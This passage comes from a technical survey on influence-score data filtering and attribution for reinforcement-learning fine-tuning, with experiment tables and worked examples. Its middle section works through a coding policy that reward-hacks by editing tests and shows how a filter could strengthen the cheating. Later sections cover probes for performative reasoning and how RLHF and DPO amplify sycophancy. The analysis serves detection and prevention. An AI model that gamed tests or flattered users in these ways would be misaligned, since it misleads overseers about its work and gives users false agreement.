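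DTV, from Jia and colleagues, drops data whose gradients oppose the average gradient. In the PPO experiments, it scores segments of episodes once per round and keeps the same decisions for all passes. In the empty MiniGrid room that Hu and colleagues used, DTV's leave-one-out variant, DTV-Loo, learned faster than IIF but ended at a similar return. In a harder room, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, both versions of DTV clearly beat IIF and PPO. Jia and colleagues ran IIF with $p=12.5\%$, the value Hu and colleagues had chosen for the empty room, so a different value might have narrowed the gap.

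For GRPO they trained Gemma-3-1B-IT, a one-billion-parameter model, on the GSM8K set of grade-school math problems. The table gives its test accuracy, with the standard deviation over five seeds. For the last column, they corrupted the training rewards by reversing the reward ranking in 20 percent of the prompt groups.

| Method | Correct rewards | 20% of groups reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.472 | 0.472 |
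| GRPO | 0.483 ± 0.008 | 0.473 ± 0.009 |
| Random, 5% dropped | 0.521 ± 0.034 | 0.410 ± 0.203 |
| Random, 10% dropped | 0.451 ± 0.118 | 0.513 ± 0.043 |
| Lowest advantages, 5% dropped | 0.452 ± 0.210 | 0.444 ± 0.169 |
| Lowest advantages, 10% dropped | 0.497 ± 0.113 | 0.378 ± 0.198 |
| DTV | 0.548 ± 0.008 | 0.541 ± 0.014 |
| DTV-Loo | 0.542 ± 0.014 | 0.523 ± 0.010 |

DTV clearly beats ordinary GRPO here. Its advantage over dropping a random 5 percent is less certain, because the gap of 0.028 is less than two standard errors with five seeds. DTV's results also varied much less from seed to seed than random filtering's, which is a practical advantage even if the true average gain is smaller than measured.

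The result on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition is much weaker evidence. It rests on one training run per method, since each run took more than 140 hours. DTV-Loo raised accuracy from 10.6 to 13.3 percent, while ordinary GRPO stayed at 10.6 and DTV fell to 9.2. With 16 attempts per problem, DTV-Loo solved 13 of the 30 problems at least once and GRPO solved 12. A different seed could easily reverse differences of this size.

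### Choosing prompts or dropping duplicates

A response filter discards text that the policy has already generated, and for reasoning models, generation can take most of the training time. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, measured 320 seconds for generating a batch of long responses and 36 seconds for the forward and backward pass. Dropping half the responses after generation would save little of that total, but choosing better prompts beforehand can save more.

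The CROPI method has the original model answer every prompt several times and stores the answers. At the start of each training stage, it computes the current policy's gradients on the stored answers, compares them with gradients from validation problems, and keeps the best-matching 10 percent of the prompts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with CROPI was 2.66 times as fast, measured in steps, as training on all the data. After 1,000 steps, CROPI reached 81.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 79.3 percent for GRPO on the full dataset. On the harder MATH problems, it scored very slightly lower than GRPO.

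The stored answers go out of date as the policy improves. If the original model failed a problem every time, its stored answers give no gradient to score, even when the current policy could now learn from the problem.

*GradAlign* avoids this by having the current policy answer all the candidate problems again in each round. It ranks the problems by the cosine between their gradients and the average gradient of a trusted validation set. By default it keeps 1,280 of 5,120 candidates, and the selection adds about 65 percent to the computation. *LearnAlign* (2025) selects problems once, before training, and gives more weight to those the model can learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 selected GSM8K problems reached 77.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the full training set. Training on 100 problems raised the score from 55.7 to 74.8 percent. In Jia and colleagues'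 GSM8K experiment, LearnAlign reached 0.501 and GradAlign 0.488, both above GRPO but below DTV.

*Learn from the Gap* (2026) prunes responses whose advantages are close to zero, because they barely affect the update. It also prunes responses that closely resemble others, to try to keep variety. It argues that similar responses have similar gradients, so common ways of reasoning get too much weight and rare ones too little. DTV does nearly the opposite. It would keep a large cluster of similar responses and drop an unusual one that opposed it. Which method is better presumably depends on whether the unusual response is a mistake or a new idea, and neither method distinguishes between the two.

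### Better training doesn't show that the scores are right

On GSM8K, too, a filter helped without accurate scores. Dropping a random 5 percent of responses raised average accuracy by 0.038 over GRPO, more than half of DTV's gain of 0.066. Some of DTV's gain may therefore come from effects that depend little on which responses are dropped, such as a change in the size or noise of the updates.

Gong and colleagues provide better evidence that the scores are informative. They trained separate models on the quarter of responses with the highest scores, the quarter with the lowest, and a random quarter. The table shows the models' test rewards, where higher is better.

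| Model | Before training | Lowest quarter | Random quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −3.08 | −4.49 | −2.04 | −1.76 |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.21 | −2.53 | −1.29 | −0.82 |

Training on the lowest quarter made both models worse than no training. The quarters are the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The scores therefore order large groups of responses correctly, but they may not rank two neighbouring responses correctly, and a response just below zero may not have done any harm.

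DTV compares each response with others to the same prompt, so the corrupted GSM8K rewards probably don't show that it removes responses with wrong rewards. If a group has two right and two wrong answers and the rewards are reversed, every advantage changes sign, and so does every gradient. The inner product of any two gradients stays the same because the two sign changes cancel. DTV then keeps and drops the same responses as it would with correct rewards, and the policy trains in the wrong direction on the ones it keeps.

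Groups with unequal numbers of right and wrong answers are less symmetrical, but the results fit this explanation. DTV's advantage over GRPO was 0.066 with correct rewards and 0.068 with corrupted ones. If its main benefit came from removing corrupted responses, the advantage should have grown much more.

DTV-Loo's lead over unfiltered training did grow in the experiment with corrupted preference pairs, which used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and extended the comparison across prompts. The lead in final accuracy was 0.029 with clean data, 0.052 with 20 percent of the pairs corrupted and 0.090 with 40 percent. Here the correct pairs in a batch could outweigh the corrupted ones, but the experiment never corrupted more than 40 percent of the pairs.

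### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

As the flattery example showed, a filter that takes its target from the buffer may remove honest responses when the reward is consistently wrong. The same could happen if a coding model starts passing the tests by editing them. This argument is based on how the scores work. None of the experiments with IIF, I-PPO, InfOES and DTV involved planting such an exploit and checking what the filter removed.

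For example, suppose a policy cheats on 70 percent of its attempts at a coding problem and attempts the rest honestly. In a GRPO group of ten responses, all seven cheating responses pass the tests, while one honest response passes and two fail. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so responses that pass have an advantage of $+0.5$ and those that fail have $-2$.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one parameter determines how often the policy cheats, with higher values making cheating more likely. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to this parameter is 0.3 if the response cheats and $-0.7$ if it is an honest attempt. Multiplying this gradient by the response's advantage gives its push on the parameter. The table shows each response's push and its score against two targets, the group's average gradient (0.35) and the log-probability of an honest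 solution.

| Response | Number | Push towards cheating | Score against own group | Score against honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and passes | 7 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Honest and fails | 2 | +1.40 | +0.49 | −0.98 |
| Honest and passes | 1 | −0.35 | −0.12 | +0.25 |

When the group is its own target, only the honest response that passed has a negative score, so DTV and DTV-Loo both drop it. If the update still divides by ten, the push towards cheating increases by 10 percent. The reward rises faster, so the filter has improved training by the usual measure.

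In this simplified model, the average gradient points towards cheating whenever cheating earns more on average than honest work, even if most responses are honest. A real model has many parameters, and successful honest solutions share features that failed ones lack. While cheating is rare, those features may keep the honest solutions' scores positive. The risk grows as cheating becomes the main difference between responses with high and low rewards.

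IIF has the same weakness when it uses the buffer as its target, although the comparison then includes other prompts. If the exploit works on only a few prompts, the rest of the buffer may outweigh it. InfOES can also inherit this weakness from its reward model.

### What an outside target changes

When the filter scores responses against honest solutions, every sign in the example is reversed. The filter then keeps only the honest response that passed, and the update makes cheating less likely. In a *GradAlign* experiment with unreliable training rewards, selecting problems with a trusted validation set beat the other selection methods. This supports using an outside target, though the experiment tested the choice of problems rather than the removal of cheating responses.

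An outside target still can't correct a wrong advantage, because a filter can only drop a response or change its weight. If the successful honest response in the example had also failed, all three honest responses would have had negative advantages, and no response in the group would have had a positive score. I-PPO would then have had nothing to train on. That is safer than learning to cheat, but the policy wouldn't learn to solve the problem either.

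If the human solutions come from easy problems where the exploit doesn't exist, their gradient may also have little to do with cheating. A few solutions to problems where the exploit is available would make a better target.

*Drop the Act* (2026) filters rollouts by an outside criterion, without computing influence scores. Its GRPO filter, ProFIL, is meant to catch reasoning that the model writes for show. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, estimates how performative each response is. If a response's average estimate reaches a set threshold, ProFIL changes its reward to zero before computing the group's advantages, then sets that response's advantage to zero as well.

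Changing the reward before computing advantages also affects the other responses. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, and the probe rejects one of the right ones. The original advantages are $+1$ for right answers and $-1$ for wrong ones. After the change, the remaining right answer, which has sound reasoning, has an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones have $-0.58$. DTV would have left the other three advantages unchanged.

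A probe's reliability depends on its training, and using it to select rollouts puts some pressure on the policy to satisfy it. If the probe misses certain kinds of empty reasoning, those responses keep their rewards and can become more common. ProFIL freezes both the probe and the model whose activations it reads, so the policy can't change the probe, but it can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

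When a training run's reward might be faulty, it would be useful to score each response against both the buffer's own gradient and a set of trusted examples. Once the response's gradient is available, the second score takes only one more inner product. It would make sense to start by reading the responses whose two scores have opposite signs. Many of these disagreements will reflect only style or subject, but if the buffer's gradient favours responses that cheat and the trusted examples favour honest ones, a reader will be able to see this before the filter removes those responses.

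## Comparing one-round scores with effects several rounds later

IIF keeps or drops a record according to its effect on a single update, but a record that improves the next policy may not improve the policy five rounds later. Liu and colleagues measured the difference with RL-IF, which estimates a record's effect over a chosen number of rounds, $h$. At $h=1$, it estimates the effect only up to the end of the record's own round, as a local score does.

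### A leave-one-out effect that crosses rounds

Suppose the optimizer uses record $z$ in one minibatch of round $k$. We restore the parameters from just before that step, repeat the step without $z$, and finish the round. The changed policy then collects its own buffer for round $k+1$ and trains on it, and so on until $h$ rounds are over. The effect of that one use of $z$ is

$$f(\theta_{k+h})-f(\theta_{k+h}^{-z}).$$

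The target is $f^{\text{return}}$ on fresh rollouts from the policy at $\theta_{k+h}$, so a positive value means that the record helped. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the other order and put a minus sign on the target, which gives the same number.)

With $h=1$, this is the exact within-round effect of one use of the record. With a larger $h$, every rerun samples new rollouts and gives a somewhat different result, so one has to average over many reruns.

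### How a small change spreads

RL-IF replaces the reruns with calculus. Let $d_{t,j}$ be the difference that $z$ makes, to first order, to the parameters after $j$ steps of round $t$. It starts as the record's own push on the parameters, $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla L_z$, and each later step updates it:

$$d_{t,j}=A_{t,j}\,d_{t,j-1}+B_{t,j}\,d_{t,0}.$$

The matrix $A_{t,j}$ carries the optimization effect. It is the curvature factor $I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j$ from the within-round formula. The matrix $B_{t,j}$ carries the sampling effect:

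$$B_{t,j}=\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla L_x\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_{t,0})^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over the records $x$ in the minibatch, and $P(x\mid\theta_{t,0})$ is the probability that the policy at the start of round $t$ produces $x$. The inner product of $\nabla\log P$ with $d_{t,0}$ is the relative change that $z$ causes in how often $x$ appears. If $z$ makes $x$ 2 percent more common, the formula adds 2 percent of $x$'s own push.

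In round $k$, the buffer is already complete, so $B$ is zero and only the $A$ factors remain. A local score includes no propagation into later rounds, and TracIn also leaves out the $A$ factors.

Liu and colleagues start from the target's gradient at the end of the window and carry it backwards through the same matrices, because following each record forwards would take far too long. At each step, they score the use of a record by taking the inner product of the carried-back gradient with the record's gradient and multiplying it by $\eta/b$. One backward pass covers every record in the window, though it needs the parameters from every gradient step.

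Their code also simplifies $P$, the probability of a record, to the probability of the action, $\pi(a\mid s)$, which leaves out the probability of reaching the state. In FrozenLake, a policy that becomes more likely to turn right at the start will also visit the squares on the right more often. The simplified $B$ includes the extra right turns but not the extra visits.

### Records that change sign

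Liu and colleagues deleted single records in LunarLander and followed the effect as $h$ grew. They show two records that look harmful at first but help after several rounds. Because they measured these effects by deletion, the change of sign isn't an error in a gradient approximation, and these records would count as harmful even with a perfect one-round score. Two examples aren't enough to estimate how common such reversals are.

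Liu and colleagues also found that one-round effects systematically overvalue records from late in an episode, and that more of these records count as harmful over a longer horizon. They don't test why. One possible explanation is that every episode starts in much the same way, while the lander's approach to the ground depends on the current policy. A correction learned for one approach may be of little use once the approach changes.

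### Predicting what happens after two rounds

To test the scores on larger deletions, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each subset. In each retraining, the changed policy collected its own later data. The table gives the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects, averaged over three seeds.

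| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

TracIn does worse than RL-IF on both robots. One-round scores estimate a record's share of one update, but this test measures effects on a policy that has since trained on another buffer, which the scores weren't designed to predict. A low correlation here is therefore compatible with accurate scores for the round itself.

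RL-IF's lead is also uncertain, because with three seeds its gap to TracIn is less than two standard errors on both robots. A correlation of about 0.2 is low for any method, so RL-IF's scores only weakly predict the effect of a given deletion. The formula describes small changes, but these deletions are very large relative to the whole buffer, which holds 4,096 records for each robot in the main experiments. RL-IF also assumes SGD, while both robots are trained with Adam.

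Liu and colleagues' test with fixed rollouts helps explain TracIn's errors. TracIn matched retraining well over a single round but not over longer horizons, while RL-IF's correlation declined only slowly up to $h=5$. Fixing the rollouts removes any sampling effect, so TracIn must be failing because it ignores how later gradient steps change the record's initial effect.

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of this work from a 2026 ICLR workshop, keeps later buffers fixed. It calls the resulting quantity replay leave-one-out and reports a strong correlation between its estimates and retraining. Replay leave-one-out is much less noisy than the full effect because nothing has to be sampled again. But it measures only the optimization effect, so a high correlation with it doesn't show whether the sampling effect matters.

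### How small is the sampling effect?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect alone is usually a good approximation. On Ant and HalfCheetah, adding the sampling term changed the correlation by at most 0.001. This is good evidence that their estimate of the sampling effect adds no predictive power on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the effect itself is small, because the estimate leaves out changes in which states the policy visits.

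On FrozenLake the sampling term did help. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of deleting single records over two rounds, using 256 retraining runs in which the later data could change. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.687 for full RL-IF, 0.538 for TracIn and 0.461 for the optimization-only version. The standard errors of the last two are about 0.16, so their order could easily be chance. The optimization-only version, which follows a record's effect through later updates but leaves out its effect on sampling, showed no visible advantage over TracIn, the one-round score.

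They also prove a theorem that limits the sampling effect. Let $A_t$ be the product of all the $A$ matrices in round $t$, and let $C_t$ be the corresponding matrix with the sampling terms included. Over the rounds after $k$,

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t-\prod_t A_t\Big\|\le\Big(\prod_t(1+\rho_t)-1\Big)\prod_t\|A_t\|,$$

$$\rho_t=G\sqrt{L_t}\,\frac{(1+\eta_t\Lambda)^n-1}{\Lambda\,(1-\eta_t\Lambda)^n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of gradient steps in a round, $G$ bounds the gradient norm, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature, and $L_t$ measures how strongly the probabilities of rollouts respond to the parameters. The largest relative contribution sampling can make in one round is $\rho_t$.

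The reassuring version of the theorem requires the learning rate to fall to half its first-round value in the second round after $k$, a third in the third round, and so on. The limits $\rho_t$ then shrink in the same way, and their combined effect grows slowly. If the limit is 0.1 in the first round, the factor in front of $\prod_t\|A_t\|$ reaches 0.56 after 50 rounds. If the learning rate and the limit stay constant instead, it reaches 116. The paper lists one learning rate per task and no schedule, so the experiments probably used constant rates.

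The curvature condition fails on Ant as well. The theorem requires $n\eta\Lambda$ to be below 1 in the first later round. Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of about 2,400 on Ant and used a learning rate of 0.0001, so $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.24. Each Ant round makes 20 passes over its buffer, so it takes at least 20 gradient steps and $n\eta\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. With 20 steps, gradient norms of at most 1 and the measured value of 12.2 for $\sqrt{L_t}$, the general formula gives an upper bound of about 90 on $\rho_t$. The sampling effect could be far larger than the optimization effect under that bound, so the theorem can't explain why the sampling term made no difference on Ant.

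To explain the difference between tasks, the paper compares the ratio $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$, which is about 0.009 on FrozenLake, 0.00002 on HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 on Ant. This fits the finding that sampling matters most on FrozenLake. But the theorem doesn't support using the ratio as a test, because the ratio falls as the curvature rises, while the theorem's limit grows. Three tasks are also too few to establish empirically that the test works.

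Even where the theorem applies, it bounds the difference between two matrices, not the relative error of any one score. When a record's optimization effect is near zero, almost all of its score can come from sampling. This could be true of the FrozenLake rollout that first steps onto a new square and then falls into a hole, because its value lies in the later data it leads to.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that including the sampling effect can reverse the sign of a record's effect. A simplified version of its example has two slot machines, A and B, that always pay 1. An earlier record has raised the probability of playing A from 50 to 51 percent, and the target is that probability after one more play. The learning rule divides each reward by the probability of the chosen machine, so a less likely choice causes a larger update.

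| Next play | Final probability of A, starting at 50% | Starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy plays A | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Policy plays B | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Average over fresh plays | 50.0% | 50.8% |

With the next play held fixed, the record lowers the final probability by about 0.1 percentage points, whichever machine the policy plays. But the record also makes the policy more likely to play A, which has a much larger effect. When the policy chooses its next play anew, the record raises the average final probability by 0.8 percentage points. Replay leave-one-out would therefore score the record as harmful to the target, even though its full effect is positive.

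This requires a very high learning rate (1.5 in the table). At 0.1, the record raises the final probability by 0.89 points with the next play held fixed and by 0.99 points with fresh plays, so replay gets the sign right and underestimates the effect by only a tenth. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that in such a bandit (a task with a single repeated choice), the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy doesn't become nearly certain of either choice. It therefore seems reasonable to ignore the sampling effect over a few rounds of small updates. Ignoring it is riskier when a task depends on exploration, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure it in their language-model experiment.

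### Filtering over a window of rounds

RINSE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF, runs ordinary PPO for a window of up to five rounds, ending it early if the average return falls. It then scores every record in the window by its effect on the policy at the end of the window, counting only the optimization effect. It drops a set share of the negatively scored records, starting with the lowest. Finally, it returns to the parameters from the start of the window and trains again on the records left in the stored buffers.

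The comparison with IIF used PPO with a smooth penalty instead of clipping. Liu and colleagues dropped the share of records that worked best for IIF and used the same share for RINSE, which is a fair setup. The data and time columns show the average amount each filter needed to reach 90, 95 and 100 percent of PPO's best return, as a percentage of what PPO needed. The last column gives the peak reward for PPO, IIF and RINSE.

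| Task | Data: IIF / RINSE | Time: IIF / RINSE | Peak: PPO / IIF / RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 / 75 | 110 / 103 | 734 / 862 / 1,643 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 / 45 | 75 / 64 | 1,317 / 1,438 / 1,470 |
| LunarLander | 53 / 50 | 76 / 90 | 99 / 195 / 195 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 / 47 | 95 / 68 | 48 / 111 / 146 |
| Hopper | 72 / 64 | 95 / 89 | 365 / 404 / 431 |
| FrozenLake | 64 / 54 | 133 / 116 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |

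RINSE needed less data than IIF on every task. On average across the six tasks, RINSE needed 44 percent less data than PPO, and IIF needed 32 percent less, so one-round scores already provided most of the improvement over PPO. The difference in peak reward is large on Ant and BipedalWalker and small elsewhere. RINSE's peak reward on Ant has a standard error of 409 over three seeds, so the true gain there could be much smaller or larger.

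IIF took longer than PPO on Ant and FrozenLake despite needing less data. Judging by the ratio of time to data, an IIF round on FrozenLake took about twice as long as a PPO round. Hu and colleagues found that IIF rounds were shorter than PPO rounds, because filtering saved more time than scoring took. Both groups dropped 50 percent of the negatively scored records on FrozenLake, so the difference probably comes from the scoring code rather than the method.

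Liu and colleagues also tested RINSE on detoxifying the language model that Hu and colleagues had used, this time training only LoRA adapters. With a window of two rounds, RINSE reached PPO's best toxicity level more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. At equal toxicity, its text was no less fluent or varied than the baseline's. Both filters dropped only 10 percent of the negatively scored responses. Hu and colleagues had dropped all of them and saved much of their time that way, so the comparison probably understates how fast IIF can be.

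### What a longer window costs

RINSE has to score the window and train on it a second time. On Ant, collecting and training took 19.1 seconds per round, scoring added 15.9 seconds, and the second training pass added 5.5 seconds. Across the six control tasks, the extra work made rounds 62 to 128 percent longer.

These timings don't fit the time column in the table. On Ant, RINSE's rounds take 2.12 times as long as PPO's and it uses 75 percent of the data, so it should take about 159 percent of PPO's time, but the reported figure is 103 percent. By the same arithmetic, RINSE would save time only on HalfCheetah and BipedalWalker. Liu and colleagues may have measured the two sets of times on different hardware, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the saving in data is much better supported than the saving in time.

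After its first filtered update, the second pass also trains on stored buffers that a different policy generated, and the mismatch grows over the window. Liu and colleagues limit the damage with a penalty that keeps each round of the second pass close to the policy it started from.

The buffers stay fixed during that pass, so replay leave-one-out is the right quantity for predicting its result. The sampling effect begins only when the filtered policy collects new data after the window. RINSE's success with optimization-only scores is therefore not evidence that the sampling effect is small.

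Errors also build up as the window grows. In the supervised experiments of *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, scores matched to the optimizer ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly when very few training steps remained, and less well when more remained. A one-round score avoids much of this error because it covers only a short window.

Liu and colleagues varied the maximum window on Ant and HalfCheetah from one round to ten. Results improved gradually up to about five rounds, then levelled off or got slightly worse. This is better evidence for the value of looking ahead than the comparison with IIF, since only the horizon changed. Ending the window when the return fell also helped. Runs with a fixed window progressed slowly and erratically on Ant and BipedalWalker, where RINSE had its largest lead in peak reward. A full Ant run has 500 rounds, so even the best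 window covers only about 1 percent of the training in which a trait could develop.

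## Deciding what the scores show about a trait built up over a whole run

An obvious way to cover the whole run is to score every round separately and add up the results.

### Adding up the rounds

Take a run of $K$ rounds and a trait target $f$, such as the contrast between flattering and neutral wording. The total change in the target splits into the changes made in each round:

$$f(\theta_K)-f(\theta_0)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[f(\theta_{k+1})-f(\theta_k)\right]\approx\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{i\in B_k}I_{k,i}.$$

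The first step is exact because every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Pruthi and colleagues prove the same result for supervised training with one example per step. The only approximation is in dividing a round's change among its rollouts.

The scores $I_{k,i}$ must include the factor $\eta/b$ and cover all the gradient steps of the round, unlike the single-step scores that IIF uses. An easy way to check a round is to compare the sum of its scores with the measured change in $f$. A large gap means that something else moved $f$, such as Adam's running averages from earlier rounds, or that the steps were too large for a linear approximation.

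The exact part is useful even without scores, because evaluating $f$ at every saved checkpoint shows when the trait rose, and one can then score only those rounds. Avoiding the last rounds of a run also helps, because noise dominated the rankings that Hu and colleagues examined from those rounds.

Each rollout must be scored with the parameters from its own round. In supervised learning, people often score every example at a few saved checkpoints and add up the scores. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this estimates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each of those checkpoints. That is reasonable for a dataset that the optimizer goes through many times. But a rollout from round 3 is used only in round 3, so its score at the round 40 checkpoint describes an update that never happened.

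The target also has to stay the same throughout the run. The return surrogate $f^{\text{return}}$ doesn't, because each round brings a new reference policy, a new buffer and new advantages. The changes in rounds 7 and 8 are therefore changes in different functions, so the values in between no longer cancel when the changes are added up. For example, when a buffer is scored against itself at the start of a round, the policy-gradient scores can't have a negative total, so the sum of these totals over a run can't fall even if the agent's performance collapses.

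With exact advantages and very small steps, the sum of the scores would follow the expected return, up to a constant factor. In practice, advantages come from a value model that changes every round, and many programs rescale them in each batch, so a score of 0.1 represents a different amount of reward in round 8 than in round 7. A fixed target, such as the log-probability of a set of trusted solutions, avoids this problem.

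### An early rollout with a small score and a large effect

Even a perfect sum over rounds describes only the path that training actually took. Suppose each round has 100 rollouts and 1 percent of the policy's responses show some habit. In the first round, one rollout shows it, gets a high reward, and raises the rate to 5 percent. The second round therefore contains five such rollouts. Each adds 5 percentage points, which brings the rate to 30 percent.

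If we delete the first rollout, the rate stays at 1 percent. The second round then contains one rollout with the habit, and the rate ends at 6 percent. The last column of the table shows the result of deleting the first rollout but still training on the original second buffer.

| | Original run | Deleted, fresh second buffer | Deleted, original second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after round 1 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
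| Rollouts with the habit in round 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Final rate | 30% | 6% | 26% |

The first rollout's local credit is 4 points, but its counterfactual effect is 24, because the policy wouldn't have produced four of the other five rollouts without it, and those four received 5 points each. The local credits are still correct, since 4 points for the first rollout and 5 for each of the other five add up to the total rise of 29.

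Following the first rollout's effect through later updates doesn't help if the later data stay fixed, because the last column also gives an effect of 4 points. The other 20 points are a sampling effect. Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from modelling this effect on two simulated robots, but they say that when it becomes dominant is an open question. It seems likely to dominate for a rare habit that training is just starting to reward.

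The 24-point effect is an average over fresh samples of the second round. When the habit's rate is 1 percent, there's a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 rollouts in that round shows it, and the rate then stays at 1 percent. If we ran the second round afresh both with and without the first rollout, the gap between the two results would have a standard deviation of about 12 points.

The effects of deleting individual rollouts can't be treated as shares of the total increase, either. Deleting any one of the five later rollouts lowers the final rate by 5 points, so the six effects add up to 49 points, but the habit rose by only 29.

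The shares in the sum over rounds also depend on the scale of the target. In percentage points, the first rollout contributed less than any of the five later ones. But if the target is the logarithm of the rate, the first rollout contributed $\ln 5\approx1.61$ of the total $\ln 30\approx3.40$, or 47 percent, and each later one contributed only 0.36. Both accounts are correct. Most targets for language models are log-probabilities, so rollouts that made a very rare behaviour slightly less rare get a lot of the credit. Anyone who claims that a group of rollouts was responsible for half of a trait therefore needs to state the scale on which the trait was measured.

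### When other rollouts would have taught the same habit

The opposite can happen when a habit is already common and consistently rewarded. Suppose that 10 of the 100 rollouts in the first round show the habit, and that each round of training adds 1 to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its rate. The first round raises the rate from 10 to 23 percent, so each of the ten rollouts gets a local credit of about 1.3 percentage points.

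If one of these rollouts is deleted and the first round then adds only 0.9, the rate after that round is 21.5 percent, so the deletion clearly mattered at that point. But the later rounds contain plenty of other rollouts with the habit, and after ten rounds both runs are above 99.9 percent and differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The rollout did push the habit up, but removing it has almost no effect on the finished model.

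Pruthi and colleagues defend TracIn on related grounds, arguing that deleting one of several copies of a training example may have no effect. In reinforcement learning the copies needn't exist yet, because the policy will generate them later if the reward keeps reinforcing the habit.

The same reasoning applies to the 24 points in the first case. Without the first rollout, the habit reaches 6 percent after two rounds, roughly where the original run was after one, so the deletion mainly delayed the habit by a round. If training continued until the habit was universal, the delay would not show in the final model. The exception is a habit so rare that the policy might stop producing it before the reward can reinforce it. The counterfactual effect of an early rollout therefore depends on when training stops and on what the policy would have generated instead, neither of which is in the rollout's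 own buffer.

### Traits that start out rare

A simple formula shows why a rare trait can grow for a long time without attracting attention. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study an idealized form of training that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a new probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ is the strength of the optimization. If $q$ is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others, and $\kappa$ is small, the trait's rate changes by approximately

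$$\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\kappa\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Here $p$ is the trait's rate under the starting policy, and $\Delta$ is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of responses without it.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 for a trait at 1 percent and 0.25 for one at 50 percent, so with the same difference in reward, the second trait moves 25 times as fast in percentage points. A trait can rise slowly for many rounds and then quickly, even if the reward doesn't change. Someone who examines only the rounds with the steepest rise will find many rollouts with the trait and a good reward, but will miss the few earlier ones that made the trait common enough to rise quickly.

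It's also hard to establish that a trait was absent at the start. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a model shows a new behaviour after reinforcement learning, it is usually unclear whether the original model lacked it or produced it rarely. If a thousand sampled responses contain no example, the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but it may not be zero. In a run with 5.3 million responses, like R1-Zero's, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 53 times even if training never made it more likely.

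Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign of $\Delta$ predicts the direction of change. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, they collected 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This procedure selects among finished responses without training the model, but a model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

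Based on the covariance, a quick check that needs no gradients is to rate every response in a buffer for the trait and see whether those with the trait get higher advantages than other responses to the same prompt. If they do, the reward is directly favouring the trait in that round. The trait can still rise otherwise, because a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change its behaviour on another. The theory omits this effect because it treats the responses to each prompt as changing independently.

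### Traits spread thinly over the data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a trait that this check would have missed. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and a checkpoint from each training stage. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, challenged each answer with prompts such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after DPO.

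Hardly anything in the DPO data looked like a cause. Only 4 percent of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A language-model judge classified 5.9 percent of the preferred responses as agreeing with the user's stance, compared with 6.4 percent of the rejected ones.

The sycophancy seems to have come from a consistent difference between the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, a large model had written the preferred response and a much smaller, far less sycophantic one had written the rejected response. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave a rate of 0.6 percent. So the data definitely mattered, but the effect didn't depend on any small subset of it. Removing up to 60,000 pairs picked out by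 an attribution method didn't reduce the sycophancy. About 75,000 random pairs from the half with the large and small models were enough to produce the full effect, and the filter left some 200,000 pairs in place, which helps explain why it failed.

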